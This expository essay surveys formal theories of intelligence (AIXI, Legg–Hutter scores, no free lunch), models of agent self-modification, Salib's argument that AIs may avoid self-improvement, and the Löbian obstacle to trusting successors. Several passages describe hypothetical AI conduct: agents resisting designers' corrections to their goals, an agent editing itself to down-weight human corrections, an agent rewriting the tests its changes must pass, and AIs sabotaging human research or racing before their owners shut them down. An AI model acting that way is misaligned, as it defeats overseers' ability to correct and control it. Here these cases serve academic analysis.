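Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the simple program learns a little in a great many environments.

AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure by construction. Before each action it considers every computable environment, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits everything observed so far. It then works out the expected reward of every course of action and takes the one with the highest. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI because, unlike a purpose-built system, it would not start out knowing much about roads.

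The corollary covers only computable predictors, so AIXI, which is not computable, isn't a counterexample. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that on a close variant of this measure, no computable agent scores as high as AIXI, but computable agents can come as close as anyone likes. One way is to store AIXI's first actions in a table and act arbitrarily after that. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, a table covering 20 steps loses at most about a millionth of the score. With four possible observations at each step, this table would have hundreds of billions of entries, and nobody has a general method for filling it in.

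The computable agents are thus like the earlier scores 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and including AIXI is like adding 1 to the list. The gain from p to p⁺ can also be very small if sequences are weighted in the same way. For example, if p already learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 100, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex and would count for less than 10⁻³⁰.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

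AIXI requires the complexity of every environment, which no program can compute in general. Finding the shortest program that prints something requires knowing whether any shorter program will eventually print it, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever finish.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the same trick as Legg's proof to show that no program can work out what AIXI would do. Suppose such a program existed. An environment could then run it and give no reward while the agent acts as the program predicts, but give full reward forever once the agent does something else. After enough steps without reward, AIXI would expect almost no reward from carrying on. Because it always gives this environment some weight, it would expect more from doing something else. AIXI would then act differently from the program's prediction, which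 contradicts the assumption that the program is correct.

AIXI is also difficult to approximate. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can both give its best answer so far whenever it is stopped and, if left running, eventually settle on the answers of AIXI as Hutter originally defined it. One reason is that a program may never be able to establish that two actions are exactly equally good. Such a program exists for a modified AIXI that accepts actions very close to the best and calculates future reward slightly differently, but nobody can tell when the program has run for long enough.

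### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to run it. Any suitable machine can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so changing machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple.

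In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show how large the effect can be. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a trap. The trap is an environment that matches the normal mixture of environments until the agent departs from that behavior, and then gives no reward forever.

Suppose AIXI uses this machine and gives the trap a probability of about 99 per cent. Breaking the rule is then worth at most about 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward outside the trap. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects that to earn more than 0.01. It never discovers its mistake, because the trap looks exactly like the normal world to an agent that keeps the rule.

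This version of AIXI can score almost as low as possible when a different reference machine supplies the weights. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Accepting only machines with short translators to and from some ordinary machine wouldn't exclude all of these contrived machines. In the 0.01 example, running ordinary programs on the contrived machine takes only about 7 extra bits, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the chosen behaviour is simple, such as doing nothing. Somebody would also still have to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines mathematically, but didn't succeed.

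The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction, where changing machines adds only a limited number of mistakes. But this guarantee is for Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation behaves the same way in the long run. If so, defenders of Solomonoff induction must accept either a method that depends on an arbitrary choice or one that nobody can use.

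I think the result undermines rankings of particular agents more than it affects whether a best one exists. Changing the reference machine changes which agent ranks highest. But as long as rewards never stop counting, the best agent is uncomputable whichever machine is used, and computable agents approach it without reaching it. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, it can behave in only finitely many ways, so some computable agent is at least tied for best, as with Christiano's fixed number of operations.

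In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) blames the problem on treating software as separate from the machine that runs it. Bennett instead starts with everything that a particular physical system can express, and proves that choosing the least specific rule that fits the examples generalises best there. Bennett calls the resulting upper limit objective, but the proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. This assumption is also a choice of weights, and it depends on which tasks the system can express.

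Without weights, one agent can be said to surpass another only if it gets at least as much reward in every computable environment and more in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent then surpasses any other, so every agent is maximal, including one that does nothing. If two agents behave differently, they first choose different actions at some point. Some environment gives full reward forever after one of these actions and none after the other, and another environment does the reverse. The corollary about predictors gives the opposite answer because its criterion allows any finite number of mistakes, whereas here a single choice can determine all of an agent's later reward.

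### The no free lunch theorem

The AI researcher François Chollet used a similar result, the "no free lunch" theorem, in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. As he describes it, the theorem shows that no problem-solving algorithm can do better than chance across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that people can understand intelligence only in relation to a specific problem.

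The two predictors from the earlier example show how the theorem works. The table gives the number of bits each predictor guesses correctly in every possible three-bit sequence.

| Sequence | Correct guesses by p | Correct guesses by p⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 2 |
| 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 0 | 3 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

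Each predictor gets 12 of the 24 guesses right, and so would any other. This is because, after any given beginning, the next bit is 0 in half of the sequences that begin that way and 1 in the other half.

Legg and Hutter had already replied to this kind of objection by pointing out that their measure, unlike the theorem, doesn't give every problem equal weight. Yudkowsky develops the same point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, someone who had seen a thousand heads in a row should still give the next toss a 50 per cent chance of tails. People don't live in a world like that, so it hardly matters how well a mind would do there.

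Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting coin tosses. One always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which is ideal for a coin with that bias. Another is Laplace's rule, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well as the fixed guess on the 73 per cent coin, and it also adapts to any other bias. A person can also notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule never detects. Solomonoff induction would detect any pattern that a fairly short program can produce. Yudkowsky thinks it would be perverse to deny that each of these methods is more general than the one before.

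The extra generality makes a mind's predictions slightly worse in a patternless world but can make them far better in a patterned one. If a coin lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses, Laplace's rule gives the exact sequence a probability about 8 times lower than assuming the coin is fair would. But if all 100 tosses land heads, Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability about 10²⁸ times higher.

This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem, which would otherwise imply that a person is no more intelligent than an octopus. But Yudkowsky claims only an informal ordering of widely separated cases, which doesn't show that every pair of minds can be compared or that the ordering continues forever. *Solomonoff induction* also accepts that successful learning always depends on assumptions that hold in some circumstances and fail in others. Generality is therefore relative to a range of possible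 worlds, however wide.

Chollet also argued that a person's surroundings set a hard limit on their intelligence. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that a mind can need some experience without needing a lot of it. People can learn to fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did, and AlphaGo Zero took three days to teach itself to play Go better than any human.

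Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little about what other designs could do by comparing people. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that isn't evidence that no other animal could. His examples are good evidence that a mind could be more capable than a human's, but they don't show that every mind could be surpassed.

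### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. To get that number, someone would have to divide all tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, and combine the results. A system that scored 3.56 under one formula would score very differently under another equally plausible one.

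They doubt that there is a single underlying ability for such a formula to measure. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing, but it isn't clear that this is the same kind of ability as solving verbal puzzles. Yet a definition of intelligence that left it out would exclude much of what human brains do. An IQ test may indicate broader abilities in people, but a program could pass one without having those abilities.

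Humans also seem less general if one considers the places where they would soon fail, such as the deep sea or the sky. They also can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation. It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge people by these standards, just as it would be unfair for a person to judge a self-driving car by how well it plays chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI systems "strange intelligences" because their strengths and weaknesses don't follow human patterns. For example, a program may misidentify a photograph after changes that no person can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence.

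Without a single scale, it makes little sense to say that intelligence doubles or grows exponentially. But the claim that every mind has a possible superior requires only that minds can be ordered, and some minds rank above others however we weight their abilities. For example, a mind that scores (10, 10) at proving theorems and diplomacy is ahead of both earlier minds, which scored (9, 2) and (2, 9).

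Leike and Hutter's result shows that these comparisons are impossible if every computable environment counts, since some environment will always reward the worse mind's choices. Anyone making such a comparison has to leave out environments like the trap. People can do this without agreeing on exact weights, but they need some idea of which environments matter.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages over AI as long as the two have different designs, and think it unlikely that any system will outperform humans at virtually every intellectual task. That prediction doesn't follow from their case against a single scale. A system could have very uneven abilities, with no meaningful total score, and still surpass humans in every one.

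## Models of whether an agent would choose to change itself

Even if a more capable mind is possible, an agent might not choose to build or become one. It might also choose a change that unintentionally ruins its goal. Several researchers have studied these choices using mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals into mathematical form. In their model, the agent acts in steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses the policy it will follow at the next step, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. In a second version it chooses its next utility function, which then determines its policy. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and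 the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, so its total is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before, and the highest possible total is 10.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns utility by winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values its future:

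- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its actions.

Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well. If it types the command, it still makes a good move at that step, but afterwards it plays aimlessly and wins nothing.

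| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps its goal | Value it expects if it types the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because typing the command would make its future self stop trying to win.

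Everitt and colleagues prove this last result for realistic agents in general. Suppose the agent's present policy is the best one by its original goal, and the agent considers switching to a policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so it expects the switch to serve that goal less well than keeping its present policy, and it doesn't switch. The next policy therefore also acts as well as possible, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that. The agent may still adopt a policy that would act badly in situations that never arise because its own choices rule them out.

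Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argued earlier that agents able to modify their utility functions won't choose to. Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof showed only that one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified, and that policies that do modify it might be equally good. In their version, every best policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, such as making its program run faster. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its present goal.

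This doesn't settle whether a rational agent must be realistic. Realistic agents correspond to the V₀ agents in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, and hedonistic agents correspond to the V_t agents.

The theorem also leaves out the main reason for self-improvement. A realistic agent in this model starts with the best possible policy, so it has nothing to gain from becoming more capable. The proof shows that such an agent won't abandon its goal, but not that a limited agent can become more capable while keeping its goal. It also doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the program that reports the score, since that changes the agent's observations and leaves its goal intact.

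Keeping a goal is a drawback if the goal is wrong. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If the designers meant its goal to improve as it learned, it will want to stop learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines goals that would avoid these problems. A corrigible goal gives an agent no reason to prevent updates to that goal. A recursively corrigible goal also gives the agent reason to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible. A line of successors with such goals would keep accepting corrections, so their goals could change a great deal over time.

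### Agents that choose slightly badly

No real agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that even small mistakes can remove the guarantee that self-modification is harmless. They consider an agent whose policy falls short of the best possible total reward by at most ε, judged from the start. Because the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step, a loss of δ that begins n steps later counts as only γⁿδ at the start. The agent can therefore accept changes that eventually lose it as much as ε/γⁿ. This amount grows exponentially with n until it reaches the most the agent could lose.

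For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent can lose the following amounts.

| Steps after the start | Most it can lose from then on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 5.6 |
| 66 | 10 |

By the last row, the agent's successors could have any goal. A more patient agent, with a γ of 0.99 and the same ε, could lose everything after about 920 steps. These limits apply to the average loss, so the agent might accept a change that leads to disaster much sooner if the disaster follows only a very unlikely observation.

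False beliefs are less dangerous in this model. Suppose an agent always makes the best choice according to its beliefs, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. Tětek and colleagues show that with γ at 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10. If its predictions are wrong by up to one percentage point instead, it loses at most about 1.7. Neither limit grows with time, because the agent keeps choosing what is best according to its nearly correct beliefs and rejects changes that look worse. They find the same for an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

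Discounting causes much of the trouble for agents that choose badly. If an agent had a fixed lifetime and weighted every step equally, a late loss would count in full at the start, so the agent couldn't accept an average loss of more than ε. An agent that truly cares less about the distant future has no reason to object to losing it. But designers may use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they would still care about the loss.

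These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose losses come close to the limit, but they don't claim that typical agents would decline this fast. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. They suggest further work on whether an agent that knew it made mistakes would be more reluctant to change itself.

### Improvements that make an agent worse at learning

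An agent can also harm itself by judging each change by its immediate results. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the "utility-learning tension" in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. In their example, a program learns to label numbers between −1 and 1 as plus or minus, using the sign of a polynomial. It can rewrite itself to use a higher-degree polynomial, which can switch between plus and minus more often. The new version always fits the known examples at least as well as the old one, so the change looks safe.

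Suppose someone labels ten examples by tossing a coin. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit all ten labels perfectly, but it will predict new ones no better than chance. Once a program can fit any ten labels, a perfect fit to ten examples no longer shows that it has learned something.

Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility by the largest number of points that the program could label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, this number is d + 1. They prove that an agent keeps a guarantee of learning from a limited number of examples, wherever its data come from, if and only if the flexibility of all the rules it could reach by modifying itself has a fixed limit.

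Under one proposal, an agent accepts a change only if it clearly improves results on separate test examples and stays within a limit set in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least a fixed margin. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the best rule within the limit has an error rate of 10 per cent, and the margin is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes. To keep improving after that, it needs a higher limit and more data to justify it.

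The agent might also rewrite the test that its changes have to pass. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring any new test to preserve the same limit, but they don't claim that this fully solves the problem.

Their theorem covers examples drawn independently from a source that doesn't change, but an agent acting in the world rarely gets such examples. An agent without the guarantee could still learn well from the data it encounters. To prove that an agent will exceed every limit, they also assume that its utility function directly rewards flexibility. The theorem gives builders a reason to restrict self-modification, but doesn't show that most self-modifying agents will lose the ability to learn.

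A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), applies the same idea to human correction. It describes an agent that learns from both its success at a task and people's corrections. If corrections tend to lower its score, the agent may edit itself to give them less weight. Ten edits that each halve this weight would leave corrections with about a thousandth of their original effect, though the agent might do its task as well as ever. This can happen even if the agent has no desire to resist people. The paper includes a small simulated example of the effect, but no evidence from systems in use.

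### When changing a goal serves it

Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment can't respond to the agent's changes to itself, but other agents often can. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an agent would want to change its goal. The agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its goal.

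Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. If one of them visibly rewrites itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other should accept $20. But if both do this, neither gets anything. In another example, an agent that wants paperclips expects to meet enemies. It gives itself a strong dislike of green paperclips and lets the enemies know. They then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

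But becoming more trustworthy can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if they can't tell which it is. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals a weak one. If an agent loses 10 in a raid and 100 when its castle is destroyed, this one loses 50 on average. A known liar loses only 10, because attackers can't learn anything from what it says and always raid.

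An agent might even give up its goal entirely. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor, which can read the prisoner's program, offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the prisoner adopts the captor's goal. If the prisoner refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The prisoner agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström adds that this depends on the agent's theory of rational choice. Functional decision theory, which he calls controversial, is partly meant to let agents make themselves immune to such blackmail.

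An agent can change its goals through a series of steps that lead to a result it would have refused at the start. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser. To build trust, both agree to value the two products equally. Suppose the alliance raises the number of paperclips from 100 to 120 and also produces 120 thumbtacks. A third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless the others adopt its goal. War would leave 20 of each product, while surrender would lead to 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Each product counts for half in the allies' shared goal, so war is worth 20 and surrender 150, and they surrender. Each step improved the first agent's prospects by the goal it had at the time, but the final result is that no paperclips are made.

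The paperclip maximiser could protect itself by adding a rule to its new goal that any later change must also serve the original goal. But its ally would then have less reason to trust it. The ally might also suspect that the maximiser had hidden a program to restore its old goal later.

How often such changes happen depends on the competition. Miller and colleagues expect an agent much more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, since it doesn't have to care what others think. If many equally advanced agents are barely surviving, they expect each to give more and more weight to being an attractive ally, until almost nothing remains of its original goal. The agents could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

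### Salib's case for holding back

An agent that can't ensure its successor will share its goal has a reason not to build one. Gans (2017) develops this idea in an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, a paperclip-making AI could develop the capability to acquire power, but it would then face the same control problem that people face with AI. It might lose the resources it needs to make paperclips, so under some arrangements for self-improvement it doesn't develop that capability.

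Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that if people should fear a more capable AI, then an AI should fear a more capable successor for the same reasons. The argument rests on the orthogonality thesis, Omohundro's drives and the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal.

Even if AI₁ copies its goal into AI₂, the two may conflict, because the goal might refer to the agent that has it. If each has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible itself, they will compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system only for its own actions.

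AI₁ may also have learned a different goal from the one its programmers wrote down. For example, if its training rewarded it for making paperclips, and it made them by bending metal, it may have come to value bending for its own sake. If it trains AI₂ with the same reward, AI₂ may discover that casting paperclips is faster, and come to value casting instead. AI₂ would then make more paperclips, but it would be useless to AI₁, which values bending. To pass on its own goal, AI₁ would have to find that goal among the billions of numbers that make up its program, and Salib says that nobody knows how to do this.

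Salib cites an experiment in which a program learned the wrong goal in this way. Its training rewarded it for opening chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and there were always more chests than keys. When researchers moved the program to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

Whether an AI would choose not to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and giving a successor the right goal. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. Improving itself also takes advanced research skills. Giving a successor the right goal is probably hardest, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with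 a particular goal. He therefore predicts that, at least if the AIs get to decide, AI progress will level off at around human ability until they learn to improve themselves safely.

An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the danger would do so for a while and then stop, whereas one that first learned how to pass on its goal would have no reason to stop. But Salib argues that if passing on a goal were easier than improving AI, people would probably be about to solve that problem too, since they can already improve AI.

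Many improvements, however, carry little risk to an agent's goal. It could get faster hardware, gather better information, build narrow tools, or make copies that work on one task and then shut down. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively safe, but replies that people might notice an AI building a chip factory, and that running much faster could change what an agent cares about. He also points out that large groups often behave in ways their members don't intend, which could apply to groups of copies. These replies are weaker against small improvements that the agent can test one at a time. Several such improvements might make it capable enough to attempt a riskier one.

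The argument also applies more strongly to some agents than to others. An agent whose goal is written as a short formula can copy it more reliably than an agent with complicated learned values, though it still faces the Löbian obstacle, a limit on how far it can prove an equally capable successor trustworthy. If so, agents with simple goals would change themselves while agents with complicated values held back. Salib acknowledges that people may also improve an AI regardless of what it prefers. And an AI that learns to pass its goal to a successor may be preserving a goal that is bad for people.

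### How good the odds have to be

An agent deciding whether to build a successor has to compare the risk that the successor won't share its goal with what the agent could achieve alone. Suppose that the agent alone would achieve 0.3 of the possible value, as measured by its own goal. A successor that shared this goal would achieve 0.9, and one with other goals would achieve 0. If the chance of shared goals is p, the expected value of building a successor is 0.9p, which is more than 0.3 if p is more than 1/3. The agent may therefore have good reason to build a successor that will probably not share its goal.

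If rivals would reduce what the agent could achieve alone to 0.1, the threshold falls to 1/9. So competition can make an agent build a successor it would otherwise consider too risky.

With the same numbers, two agents might pull each other into a race. Suppose each has a 1/5 chance of building a successor that shares its goal, so building is worth 0.18 to each. If neither builds, each gets 0.3, so neither has a reason to start. But if one builds, the other can expect only 0.1 from not building, so it should build too. Salib suggests that AI development may have this structure, in which both restraint and a race are stable.

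He thinks AIs might find restraint easier than people do, because there may be only a few AIs able to improve themselves, they might show each other their programs, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building their replacements. But showing another AI a program helps only if that AI can understand it, and understanding it may be as hard as finding a learned goal.

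An agent can also delay while it looks for a safer method. If p is 0.4 now, building is worth 0.36. If more research would raise p to 0.8, building later would be worth 0.72. If the agent gets nothing should someone shut it down first, it should wait only if it has more than an even chance of surviving until the research is finished. An AI that expects its owners to replace it soon may therefore take the risk now.

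The choice also depends on whether there is a limit to what any successor can achieve. A successor that achieves 0.9 of the possible value can gain at most another 0.1, so it should build its own successor only if the chance that the new one would share its goals is above 0.9. If each successor could achieve three times as much as its builder, without limit, the threshold would stay at 1/3. An agent with a 1/2 chance of success would then build a successor, and so would each successor that shared its goal. After ten rounds, the expected value would be about 58 times what the first agent could achieve alone, but the chance that the latest successor still had the original goal would be only about 1 in 1,000.

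## Proofs about trusting a successor that reasons better

An agent that decides a successor is worth some risk still has to judge particular designs. It has to reason about the successor in general terms rather than predict each of its actions, because an agent that could predict everything a smarter machine would do would already be as smart as the machine. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, call this limit on prediction the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and call the general reasoning Vingean reflection.

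People already trust machines whose actions they can't predict. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible lines of play, and according to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, this justified their belief that it was trying to win and would be good at it. In formal work, the principle becomes a rule that a builder may refer to its successor's actions only in general statements. For example, the builder may prove that every move the successor makes will be legal, but the proof can't depend on knowing that the next move will be with a knight.

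The realistic agents in Everitt and colleagues' model break this rule, because they correctly predict the policy that follows each change. Fallenstein and Soares find that the standard model of an agent that maximises expected utility also breaks it. They instead review work on agents that use formal proofs, since a proof can cover cases that nobody has listed. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without checking every pair. They think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but consider formal proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

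### A machine that rewrites itself only with a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already designed a self-improving machine that works this way. It starts with a program for its task, which may be quite bad, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, the information it has about its surroundings and how much reward different outcomes bring. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making it now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

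The comparison with leaving the code alone stops the machine from adopting the first improvement it finds. Suppose its present program would earn 100 if it never changed, and a rewrite available today would earn 120 but end the search. If the search would otherwise find a much better rewrite next week, leaving the code alone for now might be worth 140, so the machine can't prove that today's rewrite is the better choice. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, its resources and its way of searching.

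Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. This seems to overlook that people often adopt improvements based on evidence, without proof. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a programmer can test a new chess program by having it play the old one a thousand times. The later Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests like this instead of proofs.

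A rewrite that replaces the proof searcher raises a further problem, because to prove that it helps, the machine must also prove that the new searcher's own rewrites will help. The only information the machine has about those rewrites in advance is that the new searcher will have proved them useful, so it needs to conclude that whatever the new searcher proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of deduction, that includes basic arithmetic. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so T can express claims about what T itself proves. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

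if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who trusts T will accept the statement "If T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true." But by Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then φ." Suppose T proves □φ → φ. The following argument uses only steps that T can carry out.

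1. Assume that T proves L.
2. Then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a routine calculation.
3. L is the statement that if T proves L, then φ. T proves both L and its condition, so T proves φ.
4. By the starting supposition, φ is then true.
5. So if T proves L, then φ. But this is L itself, and T has now proved it without the assumption in step 1.
6. T can confirm that it has proved L, and from L it then follows that φ.

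If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's earlier result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Why an agent can't approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-improving agents in a 2013 draft. They wanted a way of making decisions that "tiles", meaning that an agent using it would approve successors that also use it, so that it repeats like identical tiles across a floor.

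Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if it can prove in T that doing so is safe. It wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. Since the agent can't predict which valves the successor will open, it has to prove a general statement, that any valve the successor opens will be safe to open. It knows that the successor will open a valve v only if T proves "v is safe". To finish the argument it needs

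□(v is safe) → (v is safe)

for every valve v. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular valve only if T already proves that the valve is safe. The agent would therefore have to establish the safety of every valve in advance, which is the work it wanted the successor to do.

The agent can't do this for a dangerous valve. If valve 7 releases chlorine, the agent can prove in T that opening it is unsafe. To approve the successor, it must also show that T contains no proof that valve 7 is safe. T would be inconsistent if it contained both proofs, so ruling out the second one means proving that T is consistent. The agent could avoid this problem by padlocking valve 7, but it can't take such precautions against dangers it hasn't thought of.

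This limit on what the agent can prove about its successor is called the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't make the successor more dangerous. If everything T proves about valves is true, the successor will never open a dangerous one. The agent also can't prove in T that what it proves tomorrow will be true, so the obstacle gives it as much reason to stop running as to refuse to build an equal.

An agent that overcomes the obstacle by proving its own theory consistent should worry people more. By Gödel's result, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. Consistency isn't enough for safety either. If T is consistent, so is T with the added axiom "T is inconsistent", but an agent using that theory would believe something false.

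A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one's theorems are true. Let T₀ be T, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations, the latest successor uses T₀ and can't approve even another agent that uses T₀, though it may be far faster than its ancestors and just as good at proving things about valves.

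Starting with a stronger theory doesn't remove the limit. An agent could use a theory that combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on, which logicians would label with ω, the first infinite ordinal. That agent can approve a successor that uses any of these theories, but it has to pick one. If it picks T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, a million generations remain. Larger ordinals allow more such choices, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals must end.

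### Ways round the obstacle

Herreshoff's method, in the 2013 draft, moves the countdown from the theory into the goal. The agent reasons about a whole number κ that it never specifies, and guarantees only that the plant will be safe for the next κ steps. After one step, the successor has κ − 1 steps left to cover. The theory includes a principle that whatever the same theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1, as long as κ is more than 0. Every generation can then use the same theory. The method suits goals that the agents have to meet at every step, like keeping the plant safe. It works much less well for a goal like eventually finishing a building, because κ steps might not be enough to finish it.

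Another method is to trust a successor's proofs of only some kinds of statement. Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough to make proofs that something will never go wrong trustworthy. Suppose a consistent theory describes the plant exactly and proves that no valve will ever leak. If a valve did leak at some step, the theory could prove this by calculating up to that step, and would contradict itself. But a consistent theory can wrongly prove that something will eventually happen, because no calculation up to a particular step would refute it. An agent using this method therefore can't trust such proofs.

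A builder can also keep one part of the system fixed. Milawa, a program that checks mathematical proofs, is an example from the discussion of Fallenstein's essay *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*. It starts with a simple checker, which a user can replace with a more powerful one after proving that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one could also have established. The user can later replace the new checker in the same way. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because the code that swaps the checkers never changes, and the user doesn't have to prove anything about it.

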